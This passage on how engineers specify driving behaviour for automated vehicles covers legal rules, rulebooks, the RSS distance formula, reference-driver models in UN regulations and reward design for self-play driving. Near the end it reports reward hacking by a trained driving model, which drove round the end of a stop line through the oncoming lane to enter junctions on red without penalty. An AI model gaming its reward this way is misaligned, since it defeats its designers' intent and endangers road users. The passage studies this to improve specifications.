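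Rules can also contradict each other. German law gives traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way, but where a lane ends, it requires drivers to let others in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law does not make the second rule an exception to the first. Human drivers can resolve the conflict with a glance or a gesture, but a planner's specification has to state which rule takes priority.

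Language models can do some of the translation. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, twenty rules that German courts had derived from the meaning of a solid white line. They prompted it to list who does what under which conditions, describe the scene, and only then write Prolog. It formalised 15 of the 20 rules correctly, compared with 12 when it was given examples and translated the text directly. In one of the direct translations, it wrote "and" instead of "or" for a lane meant for traffic going straight on or turning left.

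Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a better translation does not supply a threshold that the rule leaves out. Zin and colleagues found that the model often produced a predicate such as "safe distance" without defining it in metres. One of the twenty rules allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases". The researchers marked the model's translation of this rule as correct, although the rule does not list the exceptions.

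### Scoring a trajectory

A planner that must sometimes break a rule needs a measure of how badly each option breaks it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that temporal logic can supply one. For a rule that requires 5 metres of distance at every moment, the measure can be the smallest distance on the whole drive minus 5. A result of 2 means the car had 2 metres to spare, and −1 means it came a metre too close.

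The choice of measure affects which violations the car will prefer. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, give three ways to score a speed limit of 45 km/h. One is 0 or 1, another is the time spent above the limit, and the third multiplies that time by the largest excess. Compare a car that drives at 46 km/h for ten seconds with one that drives at 90 km/h for two:

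| Measure | 46 km/h for 10 s | 90 km/h for 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Violation or not | 1 | 1 |
| Seconds above the limit | 10 | 2 |
| Seconds × largest excess | 10 | 90 |

The car driving at twice the speed limit scores better on the second measure. The sentence in the law that sets the limit contains none of the three.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) scores a violation at three levels: at one instant, over the whole drive for one road user, and for all road users combined. Engineers can combine the scores by adding them or by taking the largest. If one trajectory passes a single pedestrian 60 centimetres too close and another passes three pedestrians each 30 centimetres too close, the first has the lower sum (60 against 90) and the second has the lower maximum (30 against 60).

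Xiao and colleagues also use the scores to judge a drive afterwards. A trajectory fails if their software can find another that the same car could have driven with less violation of the rules. This test suits cases where the car could not have obeyed every rule, but the result depends on how well the software models the car and on how the rules are ranked.

### How a rulebook ranks trajectories

A rulebook specifies the order of priority among traffic rules. Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy define it as a finite set of rules with a pre-order. Each rule is a function *r* that scores a whole outcome, which includes the vehicle's trajectory and what every other road user does. The score is 0 if the outcome complies with the rule and increases with the degree of violation. Under the pre-order, one rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or they can have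 no ranking between them.

Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, a trajectory may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one.

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a lane beside a solid line, leaving 2.4 metres of the lane free. The automated car is 1.9 metres wide, and one rule requires it to keep 1 metre from obstacles. There is no oncoming traffic. The car can stop behind the van, pass it within the lane with 0.5 metres of clearance, or cross the line by 0.5 metres to keep the full metre.

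| Trajectory | Progress: route blocked | Clearance: metres too close | Line: metres across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Two orders of priority give different winners:

| Priority, highest first | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, clearance, line | Cross the line | Squeeze past | Stop |
| Progress, line, clearance | Squeeze past | Cross the line | Stop |

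Censi and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their test car's planner, and its path around a stationary vehicle changed in the same way. If the engineers don't rank the clearance rule against the line rule, both ways of passing the van rank above stopping, but neither ranks above the other. The researchers consider this an advantage because a specification can leave open the choices that the engineers don't care about.

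Stopping ranks last in both orders because progress has the highest priority in each. If the engineers give progress the lowest priority, stopping ranks first and the car waits until the van leaves. A human driver would probably wait for a vehicle that is about to move and go round one that is parked. The German rulings in the study by Zin and colleagues forbid drivers to cross a solid line to pass a vehicle waiting to turn left. In the table, such a vehicle would get the same "1" for a blocked route as the van. The engineers need another predicate to tell the two apart, and must then decide whether the van is one of the "exceptional cases".

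An alternative is to give each rule a weight and add up the weighted scores. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats this as a special case in which all rules have equal rank. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for each metre of missing clearance and 1 point for each second of delay. Squeezing past with half a metre too little clearance then adds 50 points, so the car will do it to save 51 seconds. If clearance ranks strictly above travel time, the car will not squeeze past, however much time it would save.

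A drawback of strict priority is that the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one, so the threshold set for a rule matters as much as the order. If the engineers raise the required clearance to 1.5 metres, for example, the car that puts clearance first will go a full metre over the line.

The right order of priority depends on the circumstances. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty. Progress may rank above the rules on using the road, so that the ambulance can drive against the traffic. Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulation should set the priorities on safety and liability after a public debate, and that manufacturers can choose the rest. They used about 15 rules for their cars in a limited area, and estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about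 200, in about a dozen priority groups.

### A formula for following distance

The StVO requires drivers to keep far enough behind a vehicle to stop safely if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks a language model's driving decisions, makes this rule testable by adding the car's reaction time. The best-known formula of this kind comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017.

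As Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, explain, RSS is an attempt to make the legal duty of "reasonable care" precise. It has five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. For the first of these, the minimum distance between two cars in the same lane is

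d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time of the rear car. The formula assumes the worst during that time, namely that the rear car is still accelerating at a. It then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f.

In a worked example, one car follows another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s. It needs another 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres, so the minimum distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

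The result is only as good as these assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.5 seconds | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Front car hits something and stops dead | 81.5 m |

The last row breaks one of the formula's assumptions, because no brakes stop a car instantly. A car that keeps a distance of 56.5 metres complies with the formula but may still hit the wreck. The formula also assumes that the car measures both speeds correctly and that the road is dry enough for the rear car to brake at 4 m/s². It compares only two vehicles at a time.

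IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, lists a minimum set of such assumptions that any safety model for automated driving has to consider. They all concern how road users move. According to Salem and colleagues, the standard states that regulators or manufacturers need to refine these assumptions, and it doesn't specify how the operational design domain should affect them. Developers therefore have to state what they assume about the car in front, but the standard doesn't determine whether 56.5 or 36.3 metres is the right distance.

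Sogokon and colleagues cite critics who object that RSS focuses on keeping the automated car from causing an accident, when it should avoid accidents altogether. An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows a possible consequence of this focus. Their planner was driving at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles seemed to appear about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. Both were moving slowly towards it, and it could not stop in time.

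When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that were the planner's own fault over those that others caused, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road, which made the impact faster but not its fault. Censi and colleagues say that this example fully captures the idea behind RSS.

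The fifth rule of RSS requires a car to prevent accidents that others would cause, if it safely can, but the rule doesn't help when every option ends in a collision. RSS also barely addresses driving that is blameless but poor. On a busy motorway, other drivers will keep moving into a gap of 56.5 metres, and a car that slows down each time to restore the gap will annoy the drivers behind it.

### Training a model on Highway Code rules

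Developers can also use formal rules to train a network. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. Their vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces driving actions with written reasoning. They first trained it to imitate a rule-based driver on about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator, then refined it with rewards based on three checks from the UK Highway Code: suitable speed, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists in certain situations.

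For each scene, the model proposes four actions, and a simple motion model projects where each would take the car. The reward for an action is

R = (sum of rule scores) / n + 0.05 × (rules passed) / n − (distance from the expert's action)²,

where n is the number of rules that apply in the scene. Each of these scores +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if not. Training makes the actions with above-average rewards more likely.

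Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing, only the giving-way rule applies, and the expert in the recording has the throttle at 0.6. An action that copies the expert scores −1. An action that steers the same way but releases the throttle, and so begins to slow, scores 1 + 0.05 − 0.36 = 0.69, so the rule outweighs the expert's bad example.

With the best of three training methods, the share of rule checks the model passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6% on about 3,600 images it had not trained on. The other two methods reached 97.3% and 97.4%, so the differences between the three are within the variation between runs. The model's actions also came closer to the expert's.

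Before the second stage, the model did not slow down in any test scene where it had to give way, despite the average of 92.9%. Afterwards, with the best method, it slowed down in all of them. Its compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6% of scenes to 100%. Following distance hardly improved, from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 means full compliance.

Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes, but their figures for giving way are less clear. The violation rate was zero with all three rules in the reward and 6.1% without the giving-way rule, but it was also 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. All three rules reward slowing down, so the model may have learned general caution as much as it learned to give way to pedestrians.

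In this offline test, the model predicted actions for recorded images and never drove the car, so its mistakes could not move the car into new positions. The giving-way check also covers only whether the car begins to slow, not whether the pedestrian gets across.

The rules also depend on a separate vision-language model to supply the predicates from each image, such as whether a pedestrian is waiting to cross, so the grounding problem remains. If this model misses the pedestrian, the giving-way rule doesn't apply. The driving model then gets no penalty in training, and the test records no violation because it uses the same checks. CARLA provides the pedestrians' true positions, so testing against those could show how often this happens.

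As in the earlier examples, the thresholds are the researchers' own interpretation. The researchers multiply a basic following distance by only the largest of several factors for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle. If a wet road alone would double the distance and poor visibility alone would raise it by half, the two together double it. Someone else might have multiplied the factors together and tripled the distance.

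### Tracing a rule to its assumptions

Salem and colleagues criticise direct translations from law to logic because such a choice is hard to find again once it is inside a formula. The resulting catalogue of rules contains assumptions about particular situations but does not record them or the reasons for them. Salem and colleagues also make a similar point about rulebooks, because someone has to decide which order of priority suits which situation and document the reasons.

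They instead store the specification in ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of things and the relations between them. One ontology describes the road and the road users. The other links facts about a scene to permitted manoeuvres and records the legal source of each link. The researchers fill the ontologies by following the steps German lawyers use to analyse a case: pose the question, define the legal terms, apply them to the facts, and state the result.

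Their example is section 26 of the StVO, which requires drivers to let pedestrians cross at a marked crossing if they foreseeably intend to. The rules form a chain:

1. If the car detects the road markings and the blue sign, and is near them, there is a valid crossing.
2. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
3. If a pedestrian intends to cross, the car keeps its lane and stops.

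The second step is an assumption, and Salem and colleagues record it as one. If cars later keep stopping for people waiting for a bus beside the crossing, the engineers can trace the needless stops to this step and revise it. If an end-to-end network had learned the same habit from recordings, they would have no such step to trace it to.

The assumption fails in a second scene, where the pedestrian wants to cross between the car and the markings. In both scenes, the legal analysis requires the driver to stop at the crossing if necessary. But in the second, the crossing lies beyond the pedestrian, so a car that followed this instruction literally would drive through the pedestrian's path before stopping.

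A program called a reasoner can check that the rules in the ontologies don't contradict one another, but experts, including lawyers, have to judge whether the rules are correct and complete. Legal scholars don't generally accept formalised law as valid, according to Salem and colleagues, who claim only that their method makes the assumptions traceable, so that others can challenge those assumptions when a car behaves incorrectly.

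### Situations the authors did not foresee

Rules settle some new situations that labelled examples leave open, where the rules' predicates still apply. A rule to keep to the side that local law requires would have stopped the Singapore-trained planner from keeping left in Boston. The RSS formula applies even to a new kind of vehicle, provided the car can measure that vehicle's speed and the vehicle can't brake harder than the formula assumes.

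A rule is hard to apply when it is unclear whether one of its predicates holds. In the Highway Code, Collenette and colleagues found an implicit hierarchy, which their program does not model, in which people directing traffic override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. Suppose a passer-by in ordinary clothes is waving cars round a hole left by a burst water main. Whether the passer-by counts as a person directing traffic depends on what the engineers meant by the predicate, and they were probably thinking of the police.

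In the Prolog version of the Highway Code, a rule applies only if the car reports every belief that the rule requires. If no rule applies, the program returns an empty list of actions, whether the driver is free to choose or nobody considered the situation. The languages that Salem and colleagues use can in principle distinguish these cases, since a fact missing from the ontology counts as unknown rather than false, but engineers still have to find the missing fact.

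Censi and colleagues deliberately left the concept of an impossible situation out of rulebooks, so that the car can choose the least bad outcome when all of them are terrible. But the ranking of outcomes takes account only of the rules in the book. One of the rare rules they expect to need is not to scare farm animals. Without it, a car would treat two otherwise equally good paths past a field as equivalent, even if one ran right beside the horses.

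The engineers can add the missing rule later. Censi and colleagues prove that adding it at the bottom of the order leaves all earlier rankings unchanged, but the horses then matter less than the passengers' comfort. If the engineers add it any higher, it can reverse decisions they have already checked, so they need to test those again.

Vague legal terms such as "reasonable care" and "exceptional cases" let a judge rule on situations that the legislators never imagined. Zin and colleagues note that legal drafters choose such terms on purpose. When engineers replace one with a threshold, they get a rule that a program can check, but they lose the law's coverage of unforeseen situations. They could keep "exceptional" as a predicate and have a person or a model judge each case, but the judge would then need a standard, such as what a careful driver would have done.

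## The competent and careful human driver as a standard

When a rule does not settle a case, a regulator can ask what a careful driver would have done. Engineers can turn that question into a requirement by working out what a reference driver would have achieved in a scenario and requiring the automated car to achieve at least as much. They can make this comparison for any scenario, including one nobody foresaw, so they don't have to list the scenarios in advance.

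*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) uses this method for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original text of 2021, which the legal research service Lexploria reproduces, specifies some conditions in which the car must avoid a collision. In all other conditions, it requires the system to minimise the risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

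An annex to the regulation divides critical scenarios into preventable and unpreventable ones. If a simulated competent and careful driver avoids a collision, the collision counts as preventable, and the automated car must avoid it too. The choice of simulated driver therefore determines how safe the car must be. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, rules out less skilled drivers as references, because a car could match a bad driver and still be unsafe.

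### Two simulated drivers

The annex offers two driver models as guidance. Both cover three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. For a cut-in, they work as follows:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the reaction | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The other car's sideways movement would bring it into the automated car's path, and the gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance |
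| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to perceive the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Strongest braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 4 m/s² for a developing risk, up to 6 m/s² for an imminent one |
| Steering | None | None |

Model 1 also brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below two seconds. It then always brakes fully, reaching 0.774 g after 0.6 seconds. Model 2 represents a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to the risk.

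### One cut-in, calculated

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A car in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s, moves over in front of it at a steady sideways speed of 1 m/s. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and both cars are 1.9 metres wide. Model 1 depends on the gap when the other car's centre passes the 0.375-metre mark.

The gap between the cars closes at 10 m/s, so it shrinks by 11.5 metres during the model's 1.15-second delay. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 5.5 metres and the closing speed falls to 7.7 m/s. Matching the other car's speed at full braking then takes another 7.7² / (2 × 7.6) = 3.9 metres. The total is about 21 metres.

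If the gap was larger than that, the collision counts as preventable. If it was only 18 metres, model 1 itself hits the other car, at a closing speed of 24 km/h, and an automated car that does the same has an excuse. Small changes to the driver move the boundary:

| Driver | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Model 1 | 21 m |
| Reacts half a second sooner | 16 m |
| Reacts half a second later | 26 m |
| Brakes at no more than 5 m/s² | 24 m |

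The main text of the regulation has a separate formula for cut-ins. The car must avoid the collision if the time to collision is more than

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the line, provided its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then. In the example, this comes to 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres at that point. Measured at the same moment as for model 1, the gap is 19 metres. Model 2 needs only about 14 metres, because it starts to react as soon as the other car begins to move across.

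The regulation thus gives three different results for the same cut-in. At 20 metres, the formula requires the automated car to avoid a collision that model 1 could not avoid. At 17 metres, the collision is preventable under model 2 but not under model 1.

### How the models compare with real drivers

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large study of everyday driving in the United States. In each, a slower car cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the recording, kept the car at a constant speed and let each model take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

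Model 1 crashed in three of the events. It braked in 34 events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the human driver. The median difference was half a second. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly, but the model's delay before braking is the same whatever the car's sideways speed. At 2 m/s, for example, a car moves 2.3 metres sideways during the 1.15 seconds before model 1 brakes, so most of it is already in the lane.

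Model 2 avoided every crash, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five. In one case it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

These errors have opposite effects on approval. With model 1 as the reference, an automated car could pass despite crashing where ordinary drivers did not. Model 2 could make the test needlessly strict, because it may slow down at a slight wobble and so avoid a crash when a sudden cut-in follows a second later. A careful person would have ignored the wobble and crashed.

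The sample is small and leaves out drivers who steered away, were distracted or crashed. Leaving out crashes favours the humans, although they made up only three of the 685 events the researchers started with. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was average or worse. If so, a competent and careful model should have braked sooner than they did, and model 1's late braking is harder to defend.

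### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its response time depends on the conflict. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo compares its software with NIEON in the same scenarios and counts both total collisions and those that cause injury.

Waymo fitted the response times to human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. The model is a straight line:

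response time = a + b × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time is roughly how long the conflict takes to become obvious. With invented values of a = 0.4 seconds and b = 0.6, NIEON would respond after 0.7 seconds to a car that swerves across in half a second, and after 1.6 seconds to one that drifts over in two.

Engineers can make the standard stricter by lowering *a*, which is similar to choosing a faster human percentile. In the cut-in example, each tenth of a second changes the required gap by a metre. The data show how attentive people respond, but someone still has to decide which of them the car must match. Hu and colleagues faced a similar choice when they used human perception to set limits for image classifiers.

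Waymo uses the NIEON test only for conflicts that another road user starts, so the test can show whether the car responded well to a cut-in, but not whether it should have made a risky turn. Waymo relies on other acceptance criteria to judge decisions like that turn.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in general. The rules come in two texts with matching technical requirements. According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech (2026), the UN Regulation is binding on countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to turn it into domestic law.

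The UN Regulation requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver" (quoted in the British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The manufacturer must show this in a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that the car handles cut-ins at least as well as a careful driver. The argument would explain why the chosen reference driver is careful and why the simulated cut-ins are representative, and the simulation results would be part of the evidence.

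An authority reviews the safety case and the manufacturer's system for managing safety. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these reviews, and on monitoring cars in service, than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to *GlobalAutoRegs' Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

The requirements cover nominal, critical and failure situations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The European Commission's earlier *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines similar terms. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable and not critical, such as a car merging with plenty of room. Critical scenarios include very unlikely events and conditions that exceed what the system can handle well, such as low sun that dazzles a camera. In failure scenarios,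 a component breaks. Comparison with a human is harder in these scenarios because a driver has no equivalent of losing one camera out of eight.

These rules also differ in the human driver they use for comparison. Regulation 157 calls a risk unreasonable if it is higher overall than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The EU rules of 2022 compare the risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in similar services and situations, but do not require the driver to be careful.

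On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned that they had six months to object to the UN Regulation voted on in June. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027. The wait of "roughly one month" given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* does not apply to this regulation. The forum established the Global Technical Regulation on the day of the vote, with twelve parties in favour and three abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

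### Leaving the method to the manufacturer

Draft guidance from July 2026 covers how a manufacturer should show that its car is as safe as a competent and careful driver. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this concept, taking national differences into account. They may compare the car with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine several approaches, with no approach presumed to be better. They should appropriately select and interpret any data they use on human drivers.

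This wording is not final. In September, the UN working party sent the forum a revised version of the whole guidance document to consider in November and possibly adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a behaviour-based approach for lane keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, and compares the car's driving with several human driving standards. The Department for Transport also prefers a behaviour-based approach. Its ten draft principles include anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and being predictable to others.

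The department considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Small trials would not produce enough data to test such a target, and collision figures become available only after the government has had to decide whether to authorise the car.

Because manufacturers are free to choose a method, one could use model 1 as its reference and another could use model 2. A crash after the 17-metre cut-in would then count against only one of them. Manufacturers must explain their choice, so it is at least on record and an authority can challenge it.

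### Arguments about the standard

The main advantage of a reference driver is that it applies in situations that written rules do not cover. A passer-by who waves cars round a burst water main may not count as a person directing traffic, but a careful driver would slow down, look at the hole and go round it if the way was clear. The standard is also close to what people expect. In workshops for the Department for Transport, participants supported it moderately, and more strongly when they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver.

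However, engineers have modelled careful drivers in only a few conflicts, and none of these models covers water mains. In other situations, people have to say what a careful driver would do, and they may disagree. Two careful drivers may slow down by different amounts for the child beside the pedestrian crossing. The workshop participants found the phrase "competent and careful human driver" somewhat ambiguous. Negotiators met the same problem when someone proposed including animals in the UN definition of other road users, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

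One reply is that the standard sets only a minimum, so careful drivers can differ in how they meet it. If two careful drivers would both avoid hitting a child, the car must do so too, but its designers can decide how early it slows down. This minimum covers the collision but not the discomfort of a child who sees a car approach at speed. The department responds by dividing the concept into behaviours that examiners can test. This helps, although an examiner still has to decide what counts as a "safe margin".

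Some respondents to the department's call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that never tire. The department answers that average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so matching careful drivers should already make roads safer. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the UN rules could delay the benefits. It cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, but cautions that other companies' cars may do worse. Regulation 157 also requires more than matching its driver models, since a car must avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

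A good overall record can also hide errors that no attentive person would make. Suppose careful drivers would cause 60 serious crashes over some distance and an automated fleet causes 40, ten of them by driving into large, plainly visible obstacles. The fleet could pass on overall risk despite this fault. Comparing the car with a reference driver in each scenario would expose the fault, because the driver would avoid all ten obstacles, but only if the engineers had included such a scenario. They may not have, because strange errors, such as a network responding better to deer than to pigs, are hard to predict.

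Reaction models are also limited because careful drivers prevent many conflicts before they have to react. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead. A driver who responds after one second and then brakes at 7.6 m/s² stops within 13 metres from 30 km/h, but needs 27 metres from 50 km/h. If the simulation starts the reference driver at the automated car's speed of 50 km/h, the collision looks unpreventable, even though a careful driver might have passed the parked cars at 30 km/h.

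The models in Regulation 157 also cannot steer, though the 2023 survey notes that real drivers steer when braking alone won't prevent a collision. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a team from Waymo and Delft University of Technology tries to widen the coverage with a single model of how people avoid collisions. The draft guidance lets manufacturers add behaviour-based tests, which can check the speed past parked cars directly, but someone has to decide how fast a careful driver would go.

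## Rewards, human preferences and written instructions

Developers can reward a model for good driving in a simulator, train it on people's ratings of trajectories, or give it written instructions. These methods are useful when developers can't specify the behaviour they want exactly, such as how fast a careful driver would pass a row of parked cars. None of them covers every scene, so the model has to generalise to the rest.

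### What a driving reward contains

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to favour the actions that lead to the highest total. In self-play, copies of one model control all the cars, so developers need no recordings of human drivers. Almost everything the model learns about good driving then comes from the reward.

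Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained the GigaFlow driver this way. Their reward is the sum of nine terms:

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| Goal | Rewards reaching each waypoint and the destination |
| Collision | Penalises hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, more heavily at high speed |
| Off-road | Penalises leaving the road |
| Comfort | Penalises harsh acceleration and sudden changes in it |
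| Lane | Rewards driving along the lane and near its centre |
| Velocity | Rewards forward progress |
| Reverse | Penalises driving backwards |
| Stop line | Penalises crossing the line at a red light |
| Time | Takes off a little at every step, except while the car is stationary |

The simulator draws new reward weights for each car and gives them to the network as an input. A single network therefore learns many styles of driving, and developers choose a style after training by setting the weights.

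The reward's terms interact in ways that are easy to miss. For example, training discounts later rewards, so a car can score higher by running a red light than by waiting. Suppose arriving is worth 1 point, each second of delay takes 1% off, and running a red light loses 0.2 points. A 10-second wait loses about 0.10 points, so waiting scores higher. A one-minute wait loses about 0.45 points, so running the light scores higher. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, which kept their cars out of situations where the reward might favour running the light. They found that the cars also waited at much longer lights in tests.

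Developers can't take a ready-made definition of good driving from the benchmarks either. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, doesn't penalise running a red light at all, but it does penalise hard braking and reward progress.

### Red lights and stop signs in the Tartu study

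Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, followed GigaFlow's approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They hope to use the result in a real car, so they trained on a map of their own city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Their reward gives 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint. It deducts up to 1 point for crossing a stop line at a red light, and up to 1 point plus 0.1 points per metre per second of speed for a collision.

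They then tested their drivers in CARLA with all these weights at the maximum, so that the penalty for running a red light equalled the reward for four waypoints. The model that was better at completing routes still often ran red lights. On one set of routes its violation rate was 2.20, compared with 0.01 for GigaFlow. To find out why, Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the violations by hand.

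An estimated 84% of the red-light violations came from a difference between two definitions of running a light. The training reward penalised a car if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light turns red, which the training reward allowed.

The other 16%, about 18 cases, were reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The map's stop line spans only the lane entering the junction. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty. This scored better than crossing the line, although it is more dangerous.

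A penalty for being in a junction while the light is red would close this loophole, and Sisask and colleagues suggest something similar. But it could also penalise a car that entered on green and had to wait for a pedestrian. The designers would instead have to penalise *entering* on red, from any lane, and then define when a car has entered, which is where their reward and CARLA originally differed.

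GigaFlow hardly ever ran red lights. Sisask and colleagues believe its reward and traffic lights were very similar to theirs, and they can't explain why their model behaved differently. GigaFlow had a network about ten times as large and trained on altered CARLA maps, and either could have mattered. Engineers therefore can't tell from the wording of a reward alone whether a model will learn to exploit a gap in it.

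Stop signs failed for another reason. The Tartu map stores stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line. Give-way signs are far more common there, so the researchers set no penalty for driving over these lines. They reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

- In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car had to deal with.
- In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
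- In 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

The first group is what the designers wanted at a give-way sign, but it is illegal at a stop sign. The specification lost the distinction between the two signs when the map was drawn, much as a class list that merges children and adults hides the difference between them. GigaFlow had a stop-sign violation rate of 0.00 on the same routes, but it is unclear whether its reward explains this. The main text of the GigaFlow paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs, while the appendix describes one only for red lights.

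### Behaviour that no term rewards

Sisask and colleagues also tested whether their model followed rules that the reward left out. In 63 scenarios, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither slowed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenarios the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the model, its behaviour changed in only one scenario, so it was almost certainly ignoring them.

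The cars had learned to avoid each other in a way that has little to do with traffic law. When copies of the same network control both cars, it hardly matters which goes first as long as both follow the same convention. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play can produce conventions that work well but are incompatible with people. For example, a human driver on the side road in Tartu would wait at the line, but the automated car on the main road might stop for them anyway.

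Results with pedestrians were also mixed. The collision penalty was enough to teach the car to avoid hitting people, but it didn't teach the car to let them cross. When someone was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian walked across regardless, the car stopped before the crossing in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and drove across in front of them in 15%.

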